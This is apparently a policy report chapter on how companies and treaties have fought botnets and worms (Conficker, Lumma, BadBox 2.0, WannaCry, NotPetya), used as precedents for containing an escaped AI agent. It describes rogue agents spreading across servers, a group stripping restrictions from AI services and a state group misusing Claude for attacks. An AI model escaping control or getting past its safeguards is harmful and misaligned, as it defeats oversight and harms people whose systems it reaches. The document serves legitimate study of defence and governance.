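Police spent between several months and two years preparing the largest botnet takedowns. In March 2009 the Conficker Working Group, made up of companies, researchers and volunteers, had less than three weeks to arrange for registries around the world to block 50,000 domain names a day, and largely succeeded. Companies run most of the internet's infrastructure, so they can sometimes act before governments do. But they choose which threats to fight, and they have had little success in removing malware from other people's computers.

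### Conficker's daily lists of domain names

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It appeared on 21 November 2008 and got into Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that attempted infections on one research network rose from 3,000 to 115,000 an hour overnight.

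Nobody knew who had written the Conficker worm. The first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, so some researchers suspected an author in Ukraine who wanted to avoid breaking local law. Others thought it sophisticated enough to be the work of a government, but little public evidence supported this.

Most botnets of the time received commands through a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders could block. Each computer infected with Conficker used the same formula to generate the same new list of 250 names every day, under endings such as .com and .info, and then tried to contact them. The author could run the formula too, and needed to register only one of the day's names to reach the botnet.

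Researchers soon worked out the formula, so they could calculate the lists in advance and register the names first. At first, some registered names one by one with their own money. Then ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates domain names, agreed to waive its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. The Conficker Working Group formed in early February 2009 around Microsoft, ICANN, academic researchers and the companies that run the main domain endings.

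The second version of the worm also used .cn, so the group needed China's help. Members expected this to be difficult, but the Chinese registry, which has close ties to the government, agreed soon after a public holiday. Some analysts believed it even took over names that already had owners, without checking who they were. But China kept the data from its blocked names on its own servers, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict in the group. Blocking names had little downside for China, while sharing the data would have shown foreigners which Chinese computers were infected.

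The author responded with a third version that generated 50,000 names a day under about 110 endings, most of them belonging to countries. This made blocking a weakest-link good, because one unhelpful registry could undo the work of all the others. Each computer tried 500 of the names. If the 50,000 names were spread evenly, about 455 fell under each ending. If one registry had refused to help and the author had registered all 455 of its names for a single day, the chance that a given computer would try at least one of them would have been 1 − (1 − 455/50,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

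### What the working group achieved

Accounts differ on how many registries helped. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) credits ICANN with securing the cooperation of all 110. The Rendon Group found that the vast majority cooperated, but a few said their national law did not allow it and some wanted a court order before blocking a name that already had an owner. *Conficker Survey* (Van Roste, 2009) reported that only 32% of the country registries surveyed had blocked the names or registered them for researchers. The survey was probably small, since its percentages fit a sample of 28, and it may have included registries whose domain endings the worm did not use. Even so, Microsoft's account seems to overstate the cooperation. None of the registries surveyed had heard about the worm from their own government.

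Members of the group considered it a success that the author never used the botnet for a major attack. On 1 April 2009, when the third version began using its longer list of domain names, they blocked every one. In the author's last known move, a week later, some of the infected computers installed fake antivirus software and a spam program called Waledac. The Rendon Group based its assessment on interviews with 15 members, who had an interest in judging their own work favorably. It also noted that the author did not seem to have tried very hard. The third version could pass updates directly between infected computers, so blocking domains would not have stopped a determined author.

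The group made one serious mistake in March, when it failed to register two or three domain names in time and nearly a million computers upgraded to the worm's third version.

One member called the effort to clean infected computers an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still had one of the first two versions. Many ran counterfeit copies of Windows, and their owners were less likely to install Microsoft's fixes. Volunteers were exhausted, and some country registries had announced that they would stop blocking domain names. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although government money had funded some of the research the group relied on.

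Conficker is still an encouraging example of cooperation between rivals. American companies and a Chinese registry were working against the same worm within weeks, while nobody could rule out that a state had written it. It probably helped that the request came from engineers and that no government had publicly accused another.

### How Microsoft uses civil courts

A registry that requires a court order to take a domain name from its owner will not act on a volunteer's request. In February 2010 Microsoft found a way to get such orders quickly when it brought a case against Waledac, the spam program that Conficker had installed the year before. It sued 27 unnamed people in a Virginia court, and the judge ordered 277 domains cut off before the defendants knew of the case. Microsoft has used the method many times since, and other companies have copied it.

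The company first files its complaint under seal, usually against "John Does", and asks the judge to hear it without the defendants, so that they get no warning. If the judge agrees, the court issues a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts 14 days. Registries then transfer the domains to the company, which redirects the traffic from infected computers to its own sinkhole. The company tells the defendants only after this, often by email or on a website. The judge then holds a hearing on a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer, and usually nobody appears for the defence. Meanwhile, billing records from registries and hosting companies may reveal who the defendants are.

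### Lumma Stealer

Lumma was a program for stealing passwords, bank details and cryptocurrency. Its main developer, who is based in Russia, rented it to other criminals and said in 2023 that he had about 400 active clients. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025), the program infected more than 394,000 Windows computers in the two months to 16 May 2025.

Microsoft filed its case in Georgia on 13 May and used the resulting order to seize or block about 2,300 domains. It arranged to redirect traffic from more than 1,300 of them to its sinkholes. The US Justice Department seized Lumma's central command system at the same time, and European and Japanese police units had servers in their own regions suspended. Six security and internet companies also helped. The operation avoided some of the legal trouble over the Emotet removal because each authority acted on its own territory.

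Nobody arrested the developer. Microsoft said that because he could operate openly, it was important for countries to address safe havens and enforce due diligence under international law, but it did not say outright that Russia had broken that duty.

Lumma recovered, but later in 2025 someone published the identities of its alleged core members. Trend Micro linked this exposure to a marked fall in Lumma's activity, and many customers moved to rival programs such as Vidar and StealC. Lumma's activity then rose again, and by February 2026 the security company Bitdefender was reporting a surge (Paganini, 2026, *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption*). The court order delayed the criminals and cost them money, but demand for stolen passwords was high and other sellers were ready to meet it.

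### BadBox 2.0

BadBox 2.0 is a closer parallel to the kind of outbreak on household devices that Anthropic has warned about. It was a botnet of more than ten million devices, mostly cheap television boxes that ran the open-source version of Android. Criminals had installed malware on many of them before they were sold. They used the devices to generate fake ad views and sold other criminals access to the owners' internet connections.

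Google sued 25 unnamed defendants in New York and got its first court order on 30 May 2025, but announced the case only on 17 July, in *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) required domain registries to give Google control of the listed domains, within three to five business days if practicable. Google could ask hosting companies to block traffic, disconnect servers, preserve evidence and hand over customers' contact details, all without warning the defendants. It could also ask the judge to add any other domains it found.

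The BadBox 2.0 botnet seems to have survived the lawsuit. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in January 2026 the operators of another botnet, Kimwolf, shared a screenshot that apparently showed them logged in to BadBox's control panel. A source said this access let them load their own software onto BadBox's television boxes. Google and the FBI were still looking for the people behind BadBox. If the screenshot is genuine, the control system still worked after the lawsuit, and a second criminal group could use it.

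Google then acted against residential proxy networks, businesses that sell access to such devices and make their customers' traffic appear to come from somebody's home. In January it took legal action to seize domains of IPIDEA, one of the largest, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). In July it acted with the FBI, the network company Lumen and others against NetNut, which had at least 2 million devices. Google needed no court order for its part in the July operation because NetNut controlled its software through Google accounts, which Google closed.

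Residential proxy networks are hard to stop because a network that loses its devices buys capacity from competitors and resells it, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026). In one week in June, 316 groups of attackers, including criminals and spies, used what Google suspected were NetNut devices. A rogue agent with money could presumably buy the same service, and investigators would then trace its attacks to the home of someone uninvolved.

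### Lawsuits and account bans over AI abuse

In December 2024 Microsoft used the same court method against a group it calls Storm-2139, which was misusing AI. The group had collected customers' login credentials exposed online and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own. The group removed restrictions on what the services would produce and sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities and other people without their consent.

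The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the court unsealed the case in January, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members wrote to those lawyers to blame each other. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

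Google has brought similar cases. It sued an alleged Chinese group over software that used Gemini, its AI model, to help build scam websites, which had defrauded more than 100,000 people, according to Law360's *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites*. In what appears to be the same case, a New York judge barred the group from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams (Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*). People who ignore criminal law are unlikely to obey such an order. It is probably useful mainly because Google can show it to other companies whose services the group uses.

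AI developers more often just close accounts. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had jointly shut out five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Developers have since published regular reports on the misuse they find. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. The company had spent ten days mapping the operation while banning accounts, warning victims and contacting the authorities.

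Such a report can help defenders in many countries, but it may also accuse a government. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group without publishing the technical traces that would have let outsiders check its finding, and some security researchers complained. After an outbreak, a developer might therefore be the first to say publicly who was responsible, before any government had decided whether it wanted a public attribution.

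Bans are also easy to get around. A banned user can open a new account, go to another company or download an open-weight model. Storm-2139 used the credentials of legitimate customers, so closing those accounts would have punished its victims.

In all these cases, people directed the harm. It is unclear whether companies have yet worked together to stop an agent that nobody controlled. Such an agent would be harder to stop through the courts, because there might be nobody to sue. American law allows the government to bring a forfeiture case against property itself, such as a domain name, so prosecutors might have to apply for the court order instead.

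### After the weights have been downloaded

In the BadBox case, Google was in a similar position to a company that has released an open-weight model. Google created Android and gives the basic software away, so anyone can put it on a television box without Google's security features. Google updated its own protection software to block apps linked to BadBox, but the update could not clean boxes that lacked that software.

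The developer of an open-weight model would have no more control than that over downloaded copies. It could ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove the model, which would slow new downloads, but people who already had the model could keep sharing it. If whoever released the agent could be identified, the developer could also sue them for breaking the model's licence.

The developer could probably help most by sharing what it knows about the model. It might be able to tell defenders how to recognise the model from its behaviour, which tasks it usually fails at and which inputs make it stop or lose track of its goal. Defenders could leave such inputs on machines where the agent was likely to read them. This might not work for long, since someone could retrain the model to ignore them. The developer would also have to be careful about whom it told, because criminals could use the same information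 against customers who run the model legitimately.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that these companies act across the world with the permission of a single country's court. The New York judge ordered the BadBox defendants to stop "anywhere in the world". The court claimed jurisdiction partly because tens of thousands of the infected devices were in its district. By that reasoning, courts in many other countries could also have claimed jurisdiction. The US government would be unlikely to accept such an order from a Chinese court.

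The companies can reply that the orders reach less far than they seem to. A foreign hosting company with no business in the United States can ignore an American court, which is why Microsoft needed European and Japanese help against Lumma. Defendants can also contest the case in court. Two men whom Google accused of running a botnet called Glupteba did so, and the judge set aside the first finding against them, though they eventually lost because they did not cooperate with the exchange of evidence, according to SDNY Blog. But American companies run .com and several other popular domain endings, so an American judge can take those domains from owners anywhere. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, described Google's suit against the operators of the Badbox botnet as a company stepping into a "regulatory void left by governments" (Schneier on Security's *Google Sues the Badbox Botnet Operators*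 (2025)). That void is a reason to tolerate such suits for now, though governments could fill it by agreeing to recognise each other's emergency orders.

Companies can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. The Conficker group mistakenly closed a few legitimate websites, which it soon restored. In June 2014, a court let Microsoft take over more than 20 domains from No-IP, an American company with some criminals among its customers. Microsoft meant to let legitimate traffic through, but its system failed, and No-IP said that about 4 million sites went offline. The two companies settled within two weeks.

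Judges now include some protection for bystanders. In the BadBox order, the judge asked hosting companies to move unrelated content to new domains and tell its owners how to reach Google's lawyers. Google also had to post a $75,000 bond to compensate anyone the order wrongly restrained, though that would cover little of the loss if the order shut down a large business. The more serious problem is that the judge hears only one side. At a hearing in another Google case, over scam websites, Google's lawyer said there was no legitimate interest in letting the scheme continue, and the judge granted the injunction on the spot, according to notes by Inner City Press (2025). That was probably right for a gang of scammers, but in a case involving an AI agent, a mistaken order could cut off a cloud customer whose own harmless agent looked suspicious.

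The conflict of interest is worse when the harmful agent is the company's own. In the BadBox case, Google's interests mostly matched the public's, because the botnet was defrauding Google's advertising business and damaging Android's reputation. A developer whose agent has escaped also wants to stop it, but may want to limit what outsiders learn about the cause. The developer holds the logs, decides what counts as an incident and chooses when to warn the victims, so warnings can come too late, as OpenAI's did to Australia.

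The argument for letting a developer lead the response is that nobody else can act as fast or knows the system as well. This is a good argument for letting the company shut down its agent, but not for letting it investigate itself. The BadBox order included a request that hosting companies preserve every server and record connected with the botnet. A government could require the same of a developer as soon as one of its agents escaped, and give independent investigators, such as METR and Redwood Research in the Hugging Face case, the right to see the records.

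## The Budapest Convention and the UN cybercrime convention

A government needs another government's help when an escaped agent's records or the machines it has infected are abroad. Two treaties set out how to ask for that help. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that is separate from the EU, sponsored the Budapest Convention of 2001. The UN General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. The two texts overlap heavily, but the United States belongs only to the first, while Russia and China have signed only the second. Both define hacking as something a person does on purpose, which makes them awkward to use against an agent that nobody directs.

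### How the Budapest Convention works

Members of the Budapest Convention must make it a crime to enter a computer without permission, intercept private data, damage data, seriously hinder a computer's operation, or supply tools for doing these things. They must also punish computer fraud and forgery, child sexual abuse material, and commercial copyright infringement. Common definitions matter because many governments will help a foreign investigation only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law, a condition called dual criminality.

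Electronic evidence disappears quickly because companies routinely delete their logs. Under Article 16 of the Budapest Convention, every member must be able to order a company to keep specified data for up to 90 days. Article 29 lets one member ask another to have data preserved in this way. The second country must then ensure the data is kept for at least 60 days, so that the first has time to formally request access. Once that request arrives, the data must be kept until the second country decides on it. For hacking offences, the second country cannot require dual criminality, meaning that the act is a crime in both countries, before it preserves the data.

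Urgent requests go through the 24/7 network. Each member names an office, usually in its police or prosecution service, that answers at any hour. The office gives technical advice, arranges for data to be preserved, and helps to collect evidence and locate suspects, or finds someone who can do these things. The drafters took the idea from the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia.

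A Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, would make cooperation faster. Police could directly ask a foreign internet provider who was using an account, or a foreign registry who owned a domain name. In an emergency, defined as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, contact points could obtain stored data without a formal request for legal assistance. The Medicare breach would not have qualified. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories but only four ratifications, and the protocol needs five to take effect.

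The main convention has many more members. It had 82 parties in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Seychelles and Kazakhstan joined that autumn, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*, which makes 84. The convention's influence extends beyond its members, as CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that about 85% of countries have drawn on it when writing their own laws.

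### Six months to two years for an answer

Preservation stops data from disappearing, but investigators generally need mutual legal assistance to see it. The committee of member states that oversees the convention asked governments how well this worked, and 36 members and three observers replied. The Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014) concluded that an answer normally took six to 24 months and that police abandoned many requests, along with the investigations behind them. Requests were often incomplete, too broad or badly translated. Some countries hardly used the system. Japan, for example, sent one request for data in 2013 and received 11.

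Police avoid formal mutual legal assistance when they can. They exchanged information directly 10 to 50 times as often, although courts often would not accept the information as evidence. This limitation would matter less in an outbreak, when finding and stopping the agents comes before securing a conviction.

The committee also found that members used Article 26 too little. The article lets police send information from their own investigations to another country without waiting for a request. German police did this daily, while police in France, Japan and the Netherlands did so rarely or never. Yet France noted in its reply that police could use the article to share infected internet addresses, which would be very useful in an outbreak.

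These findings are twelve years old. Governments have since agreed on standard forms for some requests, but the protocol that would do most to shorten the delays is still not in force. The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) also warns that the project supporting the committee's work will run out of funds by January 2027.

### Why Russia refused to join

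Russia was a member of the Council of Europe in 2001 and came close to signing the Budapest Convention. President Putin authorised signature in November 2005, subject to a declaration about Article 32(b), but withdrew the authorisation in March 2008.

Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention lets police in one member country read data stored in another without asking that country's government, provided someone with lawful authority over the data agrees voluntarily. For example, a company in Paris could show French police its own emails stored on a server in Virginia. Russia objected that this infringed the sovereignty of the country where the data was stored, since that country's government might never hear about the search.

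Russia's objection came after an FBI operation in 2000. Agents invited two Russian hackers to a fake job interview in Seattle, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The FSB later opened a criminal case against one of the agents. Article 32(b) would not have covered the operation, because neither hacker had agreed to it. The treaty committee has also read the article narrowly, advising that a cloud company usually cannot consent on behalf of its customers. Still, the operation makes it understandable that Russian officials did not want to give American police even a limited right of access.

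Sovereignty was probably only one of the reasons. Russia wanted a treaty that covered what people publish online as well as hacking. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* describes Russia's later proposals, which included offences of subversion and "discrediting the authorities". India's complaint was that it had not helped to write the Budapest Convention.

Russia could hardly join the Budapest Convention now, even if it wanted to. It ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe in 2022. According to the Council's *Benefits of acceding*, a non-member needs an invitation, and the current parties, which include Ukraine, must agree to it.

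### From Russia's draft to the signing in Hanoi

Russia circulated a draft UN convention in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and the EU's members voted against. The first session opened on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Western governments stayed in the talks and used them to narrow the text. The final version left out most of the political speech offences that Russia had wanted, and its definitions largely follow the Budapest Convention, as Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* notes. The General Assembly adopted the UN convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime noted that allies of Russia and China, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, signed alongside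 their adversaries.

The UN cybercrime convention had 79 signatories in July 2026 (UN Treaty Collection, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*). Thirteen more, including India, Indonesia and the Netherlands, signed over four days that September, during the General Assembly (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The total had reached 96 by 4 December (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention, which takes effect on the ninetieth day after the fortieth ratification (UN Treaty Collection, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*).

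| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | November 2001 | October 2025 |
| In force | Since July 2004 | No (3 of 40 ratifications) |
| United States, Japan | Parties | Not signed |
| Britain, France, Germany, Australia | Parties | Signed |
| Russia, China, India | Outside | Signed |
| South Korea | Outside | Not signed |

### Human rights objections and the safeguards

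Critics object most to the range of crimes the UN convention covers. Besides investigating the listed offences, governments must help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each government sets its own sentences, so a government that jails people for insulting the president or for homosexuality could ask others to help trace them. heise online's *Unlimited Evidence Gathering* reports that civil rights activists and technology companies have protested for years, fearing that governments would use the powers for repression. Security researchers also worry that the offence of illegal access could apply to people who test systems in good faith.

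Supporters point to several safeguards. Article 6 rules out reading the convention as permission to suppress free expression and other rights. Article 24 subjects police powers to proportionality and to checks such as judicial review, though it leaves the details to national law. Under Article 40, a government may refuse to help if the conduct is not a crime in its own country, or if it has good reason to think the request aims to punish someone for their politics, religion or ethnic origin. In the last week of negotiations, Iran called a vote on deleting the key paragraph of Article 6. The proposal failed by 102 votes to 23, with Russia and India voting for deletion.

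The safeguards allow a government to refuse an abusive request but don't require it to. They should therefore work reasonably well when a democracy receives such a request, but they would do little between two repressive governments.

Outsiders may also find it hard to monitor how governments use the convention. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on the role of non-governmental groups at the conference that will oversee it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that the proposals still under discussion include limits on mentioning particular countries. Under such a rule, a human rights group could hardly report abuse by a specific government.

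In January 2027 governments will discuss whether to negotiate a protocol, which could add offences to the convention. Propp sees this as another opening for Russia to pursue its agenda of controlling information. The parties can't adopt a protocol until there are 60 of them, so any new offences are probably years away.

### Applying the treaties when there is no suspect

Neither treaty mentions AI agents. The table shows how the main provisions apply to a rogue agent that has broken into computers in several countries, when police know of no one who intended the break-ins.

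| Provision | Budapest article | UN article | Use against a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | 2 | 7 | No offence unless a person intended the access |
| Damaging data or systems | 4, 5 | 9, 10 | No offence unless a person intended the damage |
| Supplying hacking tools | 6 | 11 | No offence unless the supplier intended criminal use |
| Company liability | 12 | 18 | Depends on an offence by a person |
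| Preserving data | 16, 29 | 25, 42 | Available while police investigate a possible crime |
| Searching for, copying and removing data | 19, 31 | 28, 44 | Available on the same condition, but slow across borders |
| Reading data abroad by consent | 32(b) | None | The owner of an infected machine may agree, but police may only read |
| 24/7 contact points | 35 | 41 | Available for criminal investigations |

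Criminal law does not treat software as someone who can commit an offence, even when a rogue agent plans a break-in in detail. Some countries have also narrowed the offences themselves. Azerbaijan ratified the UN convention on the understanding that illegal access is a crime only if the intruder gets past security measures to obtain data, or has some other dishonest or criminal intent.

The Budapest committee has set up a group to study the problem. The Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) tasks the group with examining whether current criminal law covers offences "against and by means of AI systems", with a final report due in October 2026. "By means of" suggests a person using AI as a tool, which is the easier case. Academic work has also focused on earlier problems. In *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, Marotta and Madnick (2025) compared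 the UN convention with more than 70 AI-enabled incidents, all from before the agent escapes of 2026.

#### An investigation against persons unknown

The powers to preserve, search and seize data require a specific criminal investigation but not a suspect. Most hacking investigations begin without a known culprit, and French prosecutors, for example, can open a case against "X". Early in an outbreak, police could not rule out a deliberate release, so they could use all these powers. They could order a hosting company to keep its logs, and they could copy the agent from an infected server and then remove it. The official commentary on Article 19 of the Budapest Convention gives virus programs as an example of data that police may need to remove. Police could also ask other members to take the same steps.

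The legal basis gets weaker as investigators learn more. If they establish that the agent escaped by accident and that nobody intended a break-in, they have no crime left to investigate under these provisions, even if the agent is still spreading. That might take months, especially with an open-weight model. But a government that did not want to help could argue early on, with a respectable legal case, that there was no crime.

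The powers are also designed for collecting evidence, not for containing an outbreak. A preservation order keeps logs but does not stop a running copy of the agent. It could even do harm if a cautious company left an infected server running to avoid disturbing the evidence. The order should tell the company to copy the server's contents, including its memory, and then switch the server off. Removing the agent is harder because police normally need legal authority for each search, which they could get for fifty rented servers but not for a million television boxes.

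Article 32(b) would help a little, because the owner of an infected computer could let foreign police read the agent's files and logs without waiting for his own government. The article covers only access to data, so he could not use it to let them delete anything.

#### The company that deployed the agent

In countries that define intent broadly, a prosecutor might argue that the deployer intended the break-in. The commentary on the Budapest Convention leaves the meaning of "intentionally" to national law. In Germany, a person can act intentionally by foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it. An executive who kept running an agent after repeated warnings that it broke into other people's systems might conceivably meet that test. The same executive would probably not be guilty in Australia, where the basic offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. Germany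 could investigate, but Australia could refuse to hand over evidence by insisting on dual criminality.

The rules on company liability only partly fit a badly isolated test. Under Article 12 of the Budapest Convention, a company must be liable when poor supervision by a manager made it possible for a person under the company's authority to commit an offence for its benefit. Such a test would fit the part about poor supervision, but not the rest of the rule. Article 18 of the UN convention is worded more loosely, but it also requires an offence under the convention.

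Governments could close this gap without amending either treaty. If they made it a crime to recklessly release a dangerous agent, they could request electronic evidence under the Budapest Convention, which covers such evidence for any crime. The UN convention would also cover these requests once in force, provided the maximum sentence was at least four years. The broad scope that human rights groups criticise would be useful here. Dual criminality would still limit the benefit, since a government could count on help only from countries with a similar law.

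#### A host that ignores a warning

If police tell a cloud company that a rogue agent is running on its servers, and the company does nothing because the agent pays its bills, the company can no longer plead ignorance. But under both treaties, aiding means helping with someone else's offence, and here nobody else has committed one. Prosecutors would have to show that the company itself committed a crime by failing to act. Many legal systems punish a failure to act only if the law imposed a duty to act, and neither treaty creates a general duty to remove harmful software. The non-binding UN norms on cyberspace come closer to such a duty, but they apply to governments.

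A formal order would give police more power than a warning, because national law can punish a hosting company that disobeys a court order to preserve data and shut down a server, whatever the agent's legal status. If the host is abroad, police would again need the other government to obtain the order. But prosecuting the owner of a hijacked television box for ignoring an email would be harsh and would not get many boxes cleaned, so it would make more sense for his internet provider to disconnect the box.

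### What the rivals agreed on

The UN negotiations produced a common definition of hacking during the worst conflict between Russia and the West in decades. Agreement was easier because each side gave up little. No government wants private hackers in its own networks, and neither treaty stops a government from authorising its spies to enter someone else's. This is an encouraging precedent for defining an AI incident by the act, as the hijacking conventions did.

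The two treaties differ on access to data. The UN convention has no equivalent of the Budapest Convention's Article 32(b), and its Article 5 denies governments any right to exercise police powers on each other's territory. Russia therefore got what it wanted on the issue that had kept it out of the Budapest Convention. Both treaties also let a government refuse a request for help that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security. A government could use that exception if it suspected a rival of releasing an agent, or feared that investigators would find one of its own.

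Neither treaty connects the United States with Russia or China, which is the most obvious weakness. The United States has bilateral legal assistance agreements with both, but they predate the Budapest Convention's rules on quickly preserving data. Countries that belong to both treaties might act as go-betweens. Britain, France and Germany belong to the Budapest Convention and have signed the UN one, as has Kazakhstan, a close partner of Russia. If they ratify the UN convention and it takes effect, a French contact point could receive a warning from China and alert the United States the same day. The contact point might need China's permission to pass on evidence, but a list of the addresses of infected computers should be less sensitive.

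Governments do not seem to be in a hurry to ratify the UN cybercrime convention. It had three ratifications after thirteen months, whereas the Hague Convention on hijacking needed ten and was in force ten months after the first signatures. Part of the delay is because the UN convention requires more changes to national law than the Hague Convention did. Governments in 1971 were also losing aircraft to hijackers, while most governments today already have cybercrime laws and other ways to ask for help.

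A treaty would not necessarily have changed the hardest cases. Russia arrested the REvil suspects without belonging to either convention. Its constitution forbids extraditing citizens such as Bogachev, whom US prosecutors charged over GameOver Zeus. Both conventions contain a version of the extradite-or-prosecute rule. If Russia and the United States had both been parties to one of them, Russia would have had to submit his case to its own prosecutors at the United States' request, but those prosecutors could still have dropped it.

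The conventions would be more useful to officials who already want to help each other. American and allied police, for example, can do so through the Budapest Convention's contact points. But an American officer who found a rogue AI agent on a server in Shanghai would have no contact point to call under either treaty.

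## WannaCry and NotPetya: who was blamed, when and to what effect

Two worms spread around the world in 2017, and nobody could recall them. WannaCry began locking computers on 12 May, and NotPetya began wiping them on 27 June. They are probably the closest precedents for an outbreak of rogue agents, because both found new machines and copied themselves without further instructions. Engineers in many countries shared what they knew about WannaCry within hours. The United States and its allies took seven months to blame North Korea for WannaCry and nearly eight to blame Russia for NotPetya, by which time there was little left to contain.

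### WannaCry and the kill switch

WannaCry encrypted the files on a Windows computer and demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. It spread to other computers using EternalBlue, code that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing, so nobody had to click on anything. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reported that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) reported more than 300,000 in 150 countries.

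England's National Health Service (NHS) was one of the worst-hit victims of WannaCry, although nobody had targeted it. The worm affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, locking 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 were disrupted, some because they had shut down their own systems for lack of central advice. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments. No trust reported harm to a patient, and none paid the ransom. The health department later estimated the cost at £92 million.

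The NHS had a plan for such an attack but had never rehearsed it locally. The emergency team heard of the problem at 1.06 p.m., but the NHS did not settle who was in charge until 6.45 p.m. Hospitals reported the attack to several different bodies, including the police. With email down, staff shared information over WhatsApp.

That evening Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered domain name. He registered it to track the infection and found that the worm did not lock a computer if the domain answered. This "kill switch" saved many machines but could not unlock those already encrypted. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, later admitted at a White House briefing that "to some degree, we got lucky".

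Versions of WannaCry without a working kill switch were soon circulating, and in August 2018 one of them stopped production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

### NotPetya and the Ukrainian tax program

The attackers behind NotPetya broke into the company that made M.E.Doc, a program many businesses used to file taxes in Ukraine, and sent out the worm as a software update. Once inside a network, it spread with EternalBlue and with passwords it found in computers' memory. The passwords let it into machines that already had Microsoft's fix for the flaw EternalBlue exploited.

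NotPetya spread so fast that it infected about 10,000 computers at Merck, an American drug company, within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to the court record in a later insurance case.

NotPetya disabled 10% of Ukraine's computers and cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, according to ICDS's *Responding to “the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History”* (2018), a commentary from an Estonian defence institute. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported that the security company ESET found 80% of the damage in Ukraine, but the worm also spread abroad through the networks of foreign companies with offices there. International Business Times UK counted 64 other affected countries. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, was also a victim. American officials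 later put the worldwide cost at about $10 billion.

NotPetya had no kill switch. Researchers found that creating a file with a particular name protected a computer, but someone had to do this on each machine, and for most victims it was too late. The worm slowed mainly because it looked for new targets only on the networks it was already in. On 4 July, Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers to prevent a second wave.

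### The first days

Jeanette Manfra, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, described the American response to WannaCry at the same briefing as Bossert. The first warning came from partners in the Asia-Pacific region, and more information followed from Europe as the worm moved west. Manfra said these warnings gave the United States time to prepare. By mid-afternoon in Washington, all the major internet providers were sharing data with her department. By 9 p.m. more than 30 companies had joined its calls, and that night the department and the FBI published technical advice for defenders worldwide. Microsoft released a free fix for Windows XP, which it no longer supported.

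Sharing information about WannaCry did not require anyone to know who had written it. When Bossert briefed reporters on 15 May, the worm had reached more than 150 countries, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Homeland Security Advisor Tom Bossert Discusses Global Ransomware Attack*. He did not name a culprit. Sharing the information had few drawbacks, since a description of the worm gave away no secrets and the fix was equally useful to everyone.

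There is little public sign that the American government worked directly with Russia or China, although Bossert said that both "took this one badly". But the Russian security company Kaspersky published some of the first evidence linking WannaCry to North Korean hackers. It also helped connect NotPetya to the group behind earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid, a finding that was inconvenient for the Russian government. In September 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Kaspersky's software because it feared the company could pass information to the Russian government.

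Cooperation helped more against WannaCry than against NotPetya, which took down some networks within minutes, too fast for a warning from abroad to help. Defenders cannot count on finding a kill switch for an AI agent, and a capable agent might change its methods once they publish a fix.

### Who accused whom

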